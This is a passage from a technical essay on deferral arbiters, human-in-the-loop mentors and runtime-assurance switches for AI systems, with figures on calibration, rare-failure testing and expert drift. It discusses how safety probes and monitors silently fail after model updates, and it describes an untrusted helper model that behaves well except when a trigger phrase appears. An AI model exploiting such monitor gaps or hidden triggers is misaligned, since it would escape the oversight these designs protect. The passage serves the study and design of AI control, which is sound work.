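The naive method fails so often because it picks the threshold that sends the fewest requests to the expert while still seeming good enough, and a threshold just at the limit will exceed it about half the time. The bound also held in the budget version. With a 30% budget, the share of requests sent to the expert exceeded 30% in 3.0% of trials with the strong expert and 4.0% with the weak one.

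δ limits the chance of ending up with a bad arbiter, and this differs from the chance that an approved arbiter is bad. In the table, 5.6% of all trials is about 8.5% of the trials that returned an arbiter. The difference can be much larger. With a simpler probe and the weak expert, the procedure returned an arbiter in only 18.4% of trials. If the violation rate there was within the 4.2% to 6.4% that Pona and colleagues report across probe designs, between 23% and 35% of the approved arbiters broke the limit. A developer who keeps trying new probes until one passes should therefore not put 90% confidence in the one that does.

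### An average over similar cases

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines the risk in this kind of guarantee as a loss averaged over the distribution of test cases. The confidence level is a probability over random draws of the calibration set. Neither number is the probability that the system is right about a particular request.

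Like the system loss in learning to defer, this average can hide a group with many errors. Doctor-patient dialogues make up 86 of the 1,586 test cases. A system could get all of them wrong and still reach 80% accuracy by getting 85% of the rest right. Accuracy also gives misses and false blocks equal weight. Half the cases in these datasets are high-stakes, so a system with 80% accuracy could miss 40% of the high-stakes requests. A developer who cares mainly about misses can calibrate on high-stakes cases alone, but has to find enough of them.

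### Exchangeability, and where a proof needs it

The calibration cases must also statistically resemble future ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines a sequence of cases as *exchangeable* if every reordering of it has the same joint probability distribution. Informally, someone who received the calibration cases and the next case in shuffled order could not tell which one came last. Pona and colleagues make the stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from one distribution. Their binomial test requires independence, and applying its result to future cases requires the distribution to stay the same.

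A related method needs only exchangeability, and its proof shows exactly where. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) covers losses that never rise as a setting λ becomes more cautious. Suppose each loss lies between 0 and 1, and write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on case i. The method picks the smallest λ for which

( L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1 ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 is the largest possible loss on the next case. Let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the average of all n + 1 actual losses, including the next one, is at most α. The chosen λ is at least as cautious as λ′, so its loss on the next case is no larger. λ′ depends only on which n + 1 cases are in the collection, not on their order. Given the collection, exchangeability means that the next case is equally likely to be any member of it, so its expected loss at λ′ is the average over the collection, which is at most α.

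This step fails if the expert changed after calibration, because the last case is then no longer equally likely to be any of the n + 1. It also fails if someone chooses the next request because earlier ones like it got through.

### The price of rare failures

A limit of 20% is far too loose for an agent that can delete a database. For rare failures the best possible evidence is a clean record, and it is easy to calculate how much that is worth. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

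(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Even a perfect score on Pona and colleagues' 555 cases would only support a failure rate below about 0.5%. Certifying a rate of one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labelled cases with no failures, or about 47,000 if one fails. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same formula to ordinary software and finds that a target of one failure in a billion takes three billion runs.

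The count includes only cases in which the failure could have happened. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer wants to show that the arbiter misses at most 1% of the dangerous ones. The developer needs about 300 dangerous requests, and finding them in ordinary traffic means labelling about 300,000 requests, unless there is another way to find them.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety tests of AI models. AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to test for harms that occur in 1% of responses, which takes 299 clean trials. It is nearly useless for distinguishing a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, because a clean result is only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate. Kaur proposes using a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones. If an unsafe model failed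 it 90% of the time and a safe one 10%, a single clean run would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean responses to ordinary prompts. Those percentages are hypothetical, and measuring them would require models already known to be safe and unsafe.

Another way to save labels is to use a fixed rule that limits which requests can reach the capable model. If only 1% can reach it, and nothing can go wrong with the rest, an overall failure limit of one in 10,000 becomes a limit of one in 100 within that 1%. About 300 labeled cases from that group, all without a failure, are then enough.

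### When there is too little data to decide case by case

Labelled data also limit how finely an arbiter should distinguish between cases. In *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) study systems that can answer directly, look up evidence, pass the question to a stronger model, or abstain. They arrange the possible arbiters in four nested classes. The simplest always takes the same action. The next divides inputs into a few groups and fixes one action for each, and the third decides case by case from a learned score. The most complex adds a fixed rule that uses an outside source of information when that source's confidence is high and otherwise leaves the decision to a simpler arbiter.

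With unlimited data, a larger class can never do worse, because it contains the smaller ones. With limited data, the arbiter may learn noise. For a score that decides when to use a fallback, Jiang and colleagues show that the number of cases needed to tell whether it helps or hurts is about

n = 2A(1 − A) · ln(2/δ) / (q · m²).

A is the chance that the score ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, q is the share of cases sent to the fallback, and m is how far A exceeds the break-even point set by the costs. The margin m matters most, since halving it quadruples the number of cases.

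| Benchmark | Cases available | Cases needed | Loss, one fixed action | Loss, rule by group | Loss, case by case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HallusionBench (visual illusions) | 920 | 23 | 1.000 | 0.909 | **0.897** |
| A-OKVQA (questions about images) | 1,145 | 45 | 0.414 | 0.390 | **0.381** |
| FOLIO (logical reasoning) | 203 | 1,898 | 0.752 | **0.720** | 0.755 |
| SMS-Spam (text messages) | 1,114 | none suffices | **0.0590** | **0.0590** | 0.0591 |

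On FOLIO the margin was only 0.053, and the case-by-case arbiter did no better than a fixed action. A rule that chose one action for each of six groups of questions did better than both, because it needs only a clear best action within each group. On SMS-Spam, another action was better than answering directly for fewer than 1% of the messages, so an arbiter could gain almost nothing.

More data doesn't always fix a weak arbiter. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, the case-by-case arbiter did worse than a fixed action even with 5,000 cases available, because its inputs did not include the text that software had read from the image. A rule that used this text when it was clear did best.

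The evidence for the formula is weaker than it appears. Jiang and colleagues calculated the required numbers from the test results afterwards, and derived the formula for a simpler choice than the four-way one in the experiments. The formula also concerns average loss, so passing it is no evidence about rare disasters. Still, it gives a developer with 200 labelled cases a good reason to start with a rule such as "send every request about medication to a person".

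### When the expert changes

All these calculations assume an expert that stays the same. Mou and colleagues drop this assumption. In the optimal deferral rule, they replace the expert's chance of being right, e(x), with a chance e_t(x) that depends on the time t, and leave the classifier's, b(x), as it was. The system should then defer when

e_t(x) ≥ b(x).

The same X-ray may therefore go to the radiologist in the morning and stay with the classifier in the afternoon. Timing matters only if the expert goes from being more accurate than the classifier to less accurate, or the reverse. An expert who gets worse but is still more accurate than the classifier should keep the same cases.

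Mou and colleagues compared a standard arbiter that ignores time with two that use it. One has a separate deferral score for each time step, and the other is a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the expert was right when last consulted. For a photograph-sorting task, they simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real online workers. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. With that expert, team accuracy was 90.4% for the standard arbiter and 93.7% for the recurrent one. With the other two experts, the recurrent arbiter raised accuracy from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. Replaying the workers' actual answers gave similar gains, although the smallest was small enough to be noise. The time-aware arbiters also did better on chest X-rays and hate speech, but the changes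 in the experts in those tests were exaggerated or invented.

Most of the recurrent arbiter's gain came from learning when to expect the expert's accuracy to decline, which it could do because the simulated expert followed the same curve in training and testing. Hiding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered the arbiter's performance by at most 0.36 points. When the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly by 15 points for five steps, the arbiter's advantage over the standard one during the drop shrank from 3.3 points to 2.4 for the first worker, from 2.2 to 0.7 for the second and from 0.9 to 0.2 for the third. In a test that ran past the last time step seen in training, with the third worker's accuracy lowered by 10 points, the recurrent arbiter did 1.6 points worse than the one that ignored time.

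A model update may come on any day, may make the model better or worse, and may affect only some kinds of request. An arbiter trained on the old model has no earlier pattern to draw on, so it depends entirely on feedback about the new one. Developers may not know about the update, because providers change a model's weights and safety policies behind the same access point, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes.

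In Pona and colleagues' system, the budget bound still holds after an update to the expert, because the arbiter decides from the request alone and will send the same share of requests as before. The accuracy bound no longer applies. The arbiters in their test sent 45.2% of requests to the expert and were 82.3% accurate on average. If an update made the expert wrong on a further 10% of the requests it received, accuracy would fall to about 77.8%, below the guaranteed 80%. The number of expert calls would stay the same, so monitoring it would not reveal the drop.

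An update to the monitored model is worse, because both probes read its activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) kept safety probes fixed and changed the models they read. Storing a model's weights at lower precision rarely mattered, but further training made 43% to 54% of the probes markedly worse at ranking dangerous inputs above safe ones.

A threshold can fail even when the ranking stays accurate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the model. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, and fell by at least half in one. The usual measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, moved by no more than 0.006 in any of these comparisons, so a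 developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the changes.

### Who supplies the new labels

Some repairs need no new labels. Shire and Kim restored the false-block rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold. Measuring how many dangerous prompts the probe now misses requires prompts labelled as dangerous. If only the expert has changed, the developer can run the new expert on the old calibration requests, because whether a request is high-stakes doesn't depend on the model. This works as long as those requests still resemble current ones and the new expert wasn't trained on them.

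Fresh labels are needed when the requests have changed, or when the capable model's own output, such as an answer or a command, is being judged. The organisation that runs the arbiter has to obtain them, because the provider has neither the organisation's cases nor its definition of an error. A hospital has to do the same when its screening software changes. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) lists replaying requests across all the approved models, scoring by people or a separate verifier, and delayed evaluation as ways to get labels. The sample should include requests the arbiter did not hand over, because normal operation gives no feedback on them.

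The arbiter can't label its own cases. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes an image generator whose verifier was periodically retrained on its own labels. The verifier's peak agreement with an outside panel fell from 0.50 after the first round to 0.19 after the fourth. A separate verifier is better, but it also makes errors. If it detects only half of all failures, certifying a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 60,000 cases with no detected failures instead of 30,000, and someone first has to measure what share of failures it detects.

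## Agents that ask for help: a theorem and a benchmark

A low average error rate is not enough if one of the errors does permanent harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that learns while it works and can ask a *mentor* what to do, as an AI doctor might ask the human doctor who supervises it. In the paper, "catastrophe" means any harm that nobody can repair, from a serious medical error to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The main theorem gives conditions under which the agent avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor does, while asking less and less often. The rule that decides when to ask is an arbiter that, as in learning to defer, hands difficult cases to someone people already trust.

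### Why trial and error is not enough

Plaut and colleagues start from online learning, the branch of theory about agents that must perform well while they are still learning. It measures performance by *regret*, the total reward of a reference policy (a rule that picks an action for each input) minus the agent's own total. The usual goal is for the average regret per step to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. An agent that makes 1,000 errors in a million steps and 10,000 in a hundred million is on track, because its error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. But this improvement can't undo an irreversible error, such as permanently erasing a hospital's records.

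The usual algorithms also learn what an action does by trying it. This is safe only if actions don't affect later inputs, if every effect is reversible, or if someone regularly resets the environment. Otherwise an untried action might be excellent or ruinous, and the agent can't tell which.

Plaut and colleagues therefore change what the agent maximises. Let μ₁ be the chance that the first step passes without a catastrophe, μ₂ the same chance for the second step if the first went well, and so on. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product

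μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Suppose one agent is 99% safe on each of 100 steps, while another is safe on the first 99 and certain to cause a catastrophe on the last. Adding each agent's chances of being safe at each step gives 99 for both. Multiplying them gives the chance of completing all 100 steps safely, which is 37% for the first agent and zero for the second.

Regret is now the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's. Plaut and colleagues require total regret, rather than the average per step, to approach zero as T grows. They prove matching results when the same chances are added instead of multiplied, so requiring the total to approach zero matters more than the switch to multiplication. The agent never observes any of these chances, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It gets all its information from the mentor's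 actions.

### A safe mentor is not sufficient

To learn anything from the mentor's answers, the agent must be able to apply them to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. If m(x) is the mentor's action on input x, and μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there, then for any two inputs x and x′

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar case is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. The possible loss grows with the distance between the cases, and the constant L limits how fast. If a doctor safely ignored a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place is probably safe.

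Even with this assumption, in the worst case, any algorithm that asks for help at a rate falling to zero has regret that grows without limit, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero, even if the mentor never causes one.

The proof uses inputs between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In every section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing which is safe in one section does not help in the next, so the agent has to guess wherever it has not asked. With a million steps, 1,000 questions, 31,600 sections and L = 1, the questions cover at most about 3% of the sections, and the agent chooses wrongly on nearly half of all steps. Each wrong choice has an average risk of about 1 in 126,000, but together they leave the agent about a 2% chance of getting through the run.

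The agent fails because the mentor's behavior has no pattern. The positive result rules this out by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn if no catastrophe were possible. Plaut and colleagues offer two versions of this condition. The first requires the class to have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is roughly the number of errors an opponent choosing the inputs one by one could force on the best possible learner. The second requires the class to have a finite *VC dimension* and the inputs not to be too concentrated in any small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class's policies can produce every combination of two answers. Rules of the form "treat spots above a certain size" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule treats a small spot and ignores a larger one. Their Littlestone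 dimension is infinite, so the theorem covers them only under the second version.

### Copy the mentor, and ask about unfamiliar cases

The first of the algorithm's two parts is Hedge, a standard method that gives each candidate policy a weight. At random moments the agent asks the mentor, and Hedge lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently from the mentor. At other times Hedge draws a policy at random according to the weights and uses it to propose an action.

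The other part, the arbiter, searches the stored cases in which the mentor took the proposed action for the one closest to the current input. If that case is too far from the input, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the case. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. For example, if the proposal is to ignore a 9 mm spot and the largest spot the mentor has ignored measured 4 mm, the agent will probably have to ask.

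Hedge limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, while the arbiter limits the damage each time. With inputs described by n numbers, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the errors grow as T^(1/(2n+1)) and the added risk of each one shrinks as T^(−2/(2n+1)). Multiplying them gives a total regret of about

T^(−1/(2n+1)),

which approaches zero. With n = 1 and a million steps, that is 100 errors with an added risk of 1 in 10,000 each, or 1 in 100 altogether. The number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which comes to 100,000, or one step in ten.

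The guarantee weakens quickly as inputs get more complex. With ten numbers per input, the same formulas give a total regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions in a million steps. Cutting that regret to a tenth would require a run 10²¹ times as long. A request to a coding agent has far more than ten relevant features, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle but does not provide a usable error rate. The algorithm is also slow because it keeps a weight for every policy in a very large collection.

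### What "similar" asks of the arbiter

The arbiter needs only the distance to the nearest stored case, not L or a way to describe the situation in numbers, but that distance has to reflect risk. If the danger jumps once a spot exceeds 3 mm, the distance between a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot has to be large, even though they are nearly the same size. For the coding agent told to clean up branches, the command that deletes a local copy may look much like the one that deletes the shared copy, but only deleting the shared copy affects other people's work.

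Plaut and colleagues prove that without the local generalization assumption, the agent can't reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor's policy is simple and the inputs are well spread out. They suggest that *out-of-distribution detectors*, which flag inputs unlike those in training, might supply the distance, but it is not yet known whether existing detectors measure the right kind of distance.

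### Situations the agent cannot leave

The first theorem covers only avoiding catastrophe, so an agent could satisfy it while achieving very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to an agent that must also earn reward. This agent's actions determine which situations it meets next, and it may be unable to return from some of them.

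They illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing in the starting situation reveals which is which. Some earlier theories would count an agent that ends up in Hell as successful, because every action there is equally good. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same situation, let each follow its own path, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's total falls short of the mentor's by almost the maximum possible amount.

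They prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier sense also does well by this measure. The proof splits the reward gap into a part from the agent reaching worse situations than the mentor would have, and a part from the agent acting worse than the mentor would in the situations the agent reaches. The total gap is at most T + 1 times the additive regret from the catastrophe problem. Since that regret approaches zero, the gap per step does too.

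The bound is again weak when the inputs are complicated. With ten numbers per input, both the total gap and the number of questions grow as T^(21/22), which Plaut and colleagues describe as "only barely" slower than T. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

### An agent that ran past the coin

In an experiment with the video game CoinRun, the agents were poor at recognising unfamiliar situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the test, in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training but can be anywhere during testing. Agents often run past the coin to the end because they have learned to go right, which earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

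In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) paired such an agent with a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent asked the second for help whenever its own choice of action looked uncertain. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, such as the probability of the most likely action, on 1,000 levels. All five led to more coins than no help, and the differences between them were not significant.

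However, the agent mostly asked for help too late, at the far right wall after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Its uncertainty rose when the level didn't end as usual, after it had already made the error. If passing the coin had been irreversible, asking for help at that point would have been useless.

Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector that learns what normal observations look like and scores how far a new one is from them. It did better than the uncertainty measures when it was given the agent's internal representation of the scene, but only slightly better when it was given the raw image. Requesting help at random moments did about as well as this detector and significantly better than the uncertainty measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because more of them came early in the level.

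They trained two arbiters directly on the test levels, with the helper present, to find out whether better timing was possible. The arbiter given the image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Both collected far more coins than the earlier methods. Their behaviour suggests that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin, presumably because going right had been enough in training. An arbiter given only a model's internal signals can't react to anything the model hasn't learned to represent.

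This result comes from one game and one training method. Random requests for help would also be a poor safeguard against rare dangers, because they would usually miss the one step that mattered.

### YRC-Bench: choosing when to ask without meeting the expert

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested the same question more widely in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, using a benchmark called YRC-Bench (YRC stands for "yield and request control"). A *novice* agent has mastered its training tasks. At test time the tasks change and an *expert* becomes available. At each step an arbiter decides which of them controls the next action, and it can return control from the expert to the novice. The arbiter must be ready before the test, without having seen the expert or the new tasks.

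The benchmark has 19 environments. Three are grid navigation puzzles with larger test versions. For example, a novice trained in a 5 × 5 room may have to find a key and open a door in an 8 × 8 one. Eleven are video games with easy levels in training and hard levels at test time. The other five are robot tasks, such as stacking blocks, with new shapes and colours at test time. The experts are agents trained on the test version for the puzzles and games, and hand-written programs for the robot tasks. CoinRun is one of the games, but only its difficulty changes, so YRC-Bench does not repeat the test with the moved coin.

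The score subtracts a penalty for every step under the expert's control, equal to a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, the arbiter loses 0.05 points for each step of help, so an arbiter that earns 10 points using 40 steps of help scores 8. When α is 1, an arbiter that leaves everything to the expert scores about zero. Since users will differ in how much they mind relying on the expert, Danesh and colleagues run each arbiter at six values of α and use the area under the resulting curve as its final score.

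They compared 23 methods:

- Three fixed rules leave every step to the novice, leave every step to the expert, or toss a coin.
- One method asks at random with a chosen probability.
- Five ask when a measure of the novice's confidence is low.
- Seven versions of an anomaly detector differ in whether they read the image, the novice's internal features, its action probabilities, or a combination.
- Seven versions of an *oracle* learn when to ask by practising on the test tasks with the real expert.

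No one could use the oracle in practice, since it has the information the other methods lack. Danesh and colleagues include it to estimate the best achievable performance.

Most of the practical methods need a threshold, and the developer can't tune it on tasks that are not yet available. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the problem on the training tasks, using a weaker, less-trained novice as the novice and the real novice as the expert. The developer picks the threshold that scores best in this simulation. Arbiters chosen this way did better than their counterparts in 14 of the 19 environments.

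That result depends on the weak novice being about as bad at the training tasks as the real one will be at the test tasks, so someone must know roughly how far performance will fall. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not arrange a close enough match, and they note that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of those. A developer who doesn't know how large the change will be cannot tell whether their own case is like the ones left out.

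No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Confidence measures did significantly better than the anomaly detector in 10 environments. In two of the grid puzzles and one game, the practical methods did almost as well as the oracle, but in the robot tasks even the weakest version of the oracle did much better than every practical method.

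| Robot task | Lead of the weakest oracle over the best practical method |
|---|---:|
| Packing pairs of objects into boxes | 13.7% |
| Separating piles | 20.9% |
| Assembling kits | 30.7% |
| Putting blocks in bowls | 35.1% |
| Stacking a pyramid | 40.3% |

Danesh and colleagues replaced one half of the procedure at a time to find its weakness. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions made little difference in most environments. Using rehearsal to choose among the oracle's candidate arbiters raised scores substantially in 10 of the 19. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule. But the oracle's candidates were more complex and had also been trained with the real expert on the real tasks, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a more complex rule from the benefit of better information.

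YRC-Bench strengthens the CoinRun finding about internal signals. In 15 of the 19 environments, oracles that saw the raw observations did better than those that relied on the novice's internal features or action probabilities. The novices had learned to do tasks alone, and that training apparently did little to make them represent their own uncertainty.

### If the helper is capable but untrusted

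In all this work the helper is safe, or at least much better than the agent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe. They write that if there is none, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether". Replacing the mentor with a capable but untrusted model affects some steps of their proof differently from others.

The limit on the number of errors doesn't depend on the mentor being safe, because Hedge learns to predict the mentor's actions and can copy a bad mentor as accurately as a good one. The limit does require the mentor to follow one fixed policy from the known class. If the mentor is a capable model, its provider may update it, or it may react to cues that the arbiter can't see. In either case, there may be no policy in the class that matches its answers.

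The limit on the damage from each error depends on local generalization, which is partly an assumption about the helper. A helper might act normally on almost every request but do something harmful when a certain phrase appears. Two requests that differ only in that phrase may be very close together. If the arbiter has stored the harmful action as an example to follow, the agent may repeat it on a neighbouring request where the helper would have done no harm.

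The limit on questions also holds for a bad helper, as long as the helper's policy is fixed and learnable. The agent will stop asking on much the same schedule whether the advice is good or bad, so a falling number of questions is not evidence of safety.

The argument's final inference, from low regret to safety, fails because regret compares the agent with the helper. If the helper causes a catastrophe on one step in 10,000, it has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one, and so does an agent with zero regret. To have a 99% chance of getting through a million steps, the helper could fail on no more than about one step in 100 million. Testing would need about 300 million independent steps without a failure to demonstrate that rate.

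The arbiter would also consult the capable model at the worst times, when a situation is unlike anything in its record and nobody has evidence about that untrusted model either. A developer could keep the familiarity test and reverse its effect, so that unfamiliar cases go to the fallback and the capable model acts only near cases someone has checked. The original proof would not cover this arrangement. In the theorem, the agent repeats an action the mentor took in a similar case, so only the risk of that action has to change gradually between similar cases. A capable model that chooses a new action each time could choose a very different one even in a similar case.

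The theorem applies again if some other party serves as the mentor. That party can be less capable than the untrusted model, and even far from optimal, but the theorem then guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues discuss 2019 work by Kosoy, who showed that an agent can eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That proof assumes finite numbers of situations and possible worlds.

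If there is no safe mentor, the agent may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) analyses an agent that abstains when an input looks unfamiliar. Its guarantee, too, is meaningful mainly when a few numbers describe each input. Abstaining also has to be safe, as it is when a coding agent leaves a branch undeleted. An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait, so it needs a fallback controller that can keep it flying.

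## The Simplex architecture: a switch that is verified, not learned

Control engineers have designed fallback controllers of this kind since the 1990s, many of them with no learning in the arbiter. In the *Simplex architecture*, an unverified *advanced controller* runs the machine most of the time, and a simpler *baseline controller* can take over to keep it safe. A *decision module* chooses between them at short, regular intervals. This module is the arbiter, and engineers write its rule by hand and prove it correct instead of training it. The proof then removes the need for another overseer to check the arbiter, provided that its assumptions hold for the real machine.

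### From safe upgrades to aircraft

The Simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose line manager refused a proven improvement because the last change to the code had halted production. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. This doesn't help with upgrades, because a new version on a minority of the computers has no effect, and a faulty one on the majority brings the system down.

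Sha and colleagues instead let different programs control the same equipment and judged them by how the equipment behaved, not by whether their outputs matched. In their demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only if its base keeps moving. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

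*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) states the rule behind this, which is that the module rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without proof that they are correct. Engineers often can't tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but they may be able to tell whether the machine will still be stable after carrying it out. Checking stability is easier than the arbiter's task in learning to defer, which is to estimate who is more likely to be right.

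Sha's example from commercial aviation is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses the 747's control laws, which had already been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

### Admissible and recoverable states

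The *state* of a machine is the numbers that describe it at one moment, such as its position and speed. A state is *admissible* if it is within the limits the engineers have set. An admissible state can still be unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, but no controller can keep it from hitting the wall.

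A state is *recoverable* if the baseline controller could take over at once and keep the machine in admissible states from then on. Let R be the set of recoverable states. At each step, the decision module predicts the state x′ that the advanced controller's command would produce, and applies this rule:

if x′ is in R, carry out the command; otherwise, use the baseline controller.

Suppose the machine starts in a recoverable state. If the module lets the command through, the next state is recoverable, because the module has just checked that it would be. If the module blocks the command, the baseline controller takes over in a recoverable state. By definition, it can keep the machine admissible from there, so the next state is also recoverable. The same argument applies at every later step, so the machine stays in recoverable states.

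The proof requires no assumptions about the advanced controller. The controller may be badly trained, or it may behave well in every test and fail in use, which is what made the perfectly trained arbiter fail in the example of ordinary and critical requests. Developers can also replace the controller without repeating the proof, whereas updating the expert in Pona and colleagues' system invalidates the accuracy bound.

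But the software has to work as designed. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex software can't corrupt the module or the baseline controller, the baseline controller always runs in time, and it still works correctly after the complex software fails.

### A car and an obstacle

A car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The baseline controller brakes at 6 m/s². The decision module acts every 0.1 seconds, and the advanced controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². If the module leaves the advanced controller in charge, the worst that can happen before the next decision is 0.1 seconds of full acceleration:

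distance covered = 30 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 3.015 m

new speed = 30 + 3 × 0.1 = 30.3 m/s

braking distance = 30.3² / (2 × 6) = 76.5 m.

The total is about 79.5 m, so control must pass to the baseline controller once the obstacle is nearer than that.

Suppose the obstacle is 80 m away. The module leaves the advanced controller in charge, which accelerates as hard as it can. After 0.1 seconds the obstacle is 77.0 m away and the car is moving at 30.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 81.1 m in the worst case, so the module switches, and the car stops about half a metre short of the obstacle.

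Braking immediately from 30 m/s takes 75 m. The other 4.5 m allow for what the advanced controller might do before the next decision. A module that reads each command before deciding needs only 78 m if the command is to hold speed, and 75 m if it is to brake fully. A module that doesn't read commands and decides only once a second would have to switch at about 122 m.

### A pilot in the advanced controller's place

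The advanced controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor repeatedly radioed the student to recover. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

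Auto GCAS has one fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. It continuously predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path, plus a margin, would touch the ground. The system thus tests for a recoverable state by simulation during the flight.

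Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98% of these. The 98% figure is a developer's estimate, but the rescues are evidence that such a switch works outside simulation.

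Preventing collisions was the design's third priority, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off. The safety argument doesn't apply in any of these situations.

The designers accepted these gaps because false blocks could have done more harm. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study of what pilots would tolerate, pilots flew at the ground from various angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

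Engineers call the wider family of such systems *runtime assurance*. Hobbs and colleagues list uses in lane keeping, small drones, spacecraft and robot arms. The standards body ASTM has published a standard for unmanned aircraft.

### Black-Box Simplex: check the plan instead of the controller

A verified baseline controller can be hard to build. When the equations of motion are linear and so are the limits, engineers can calculate both the controller and the switching rule by a standard method. There is no such direct method for most other machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore drop the requirement to verify the baseline controller. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under computer control.) Their decision module checks a specific plan each time:

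1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
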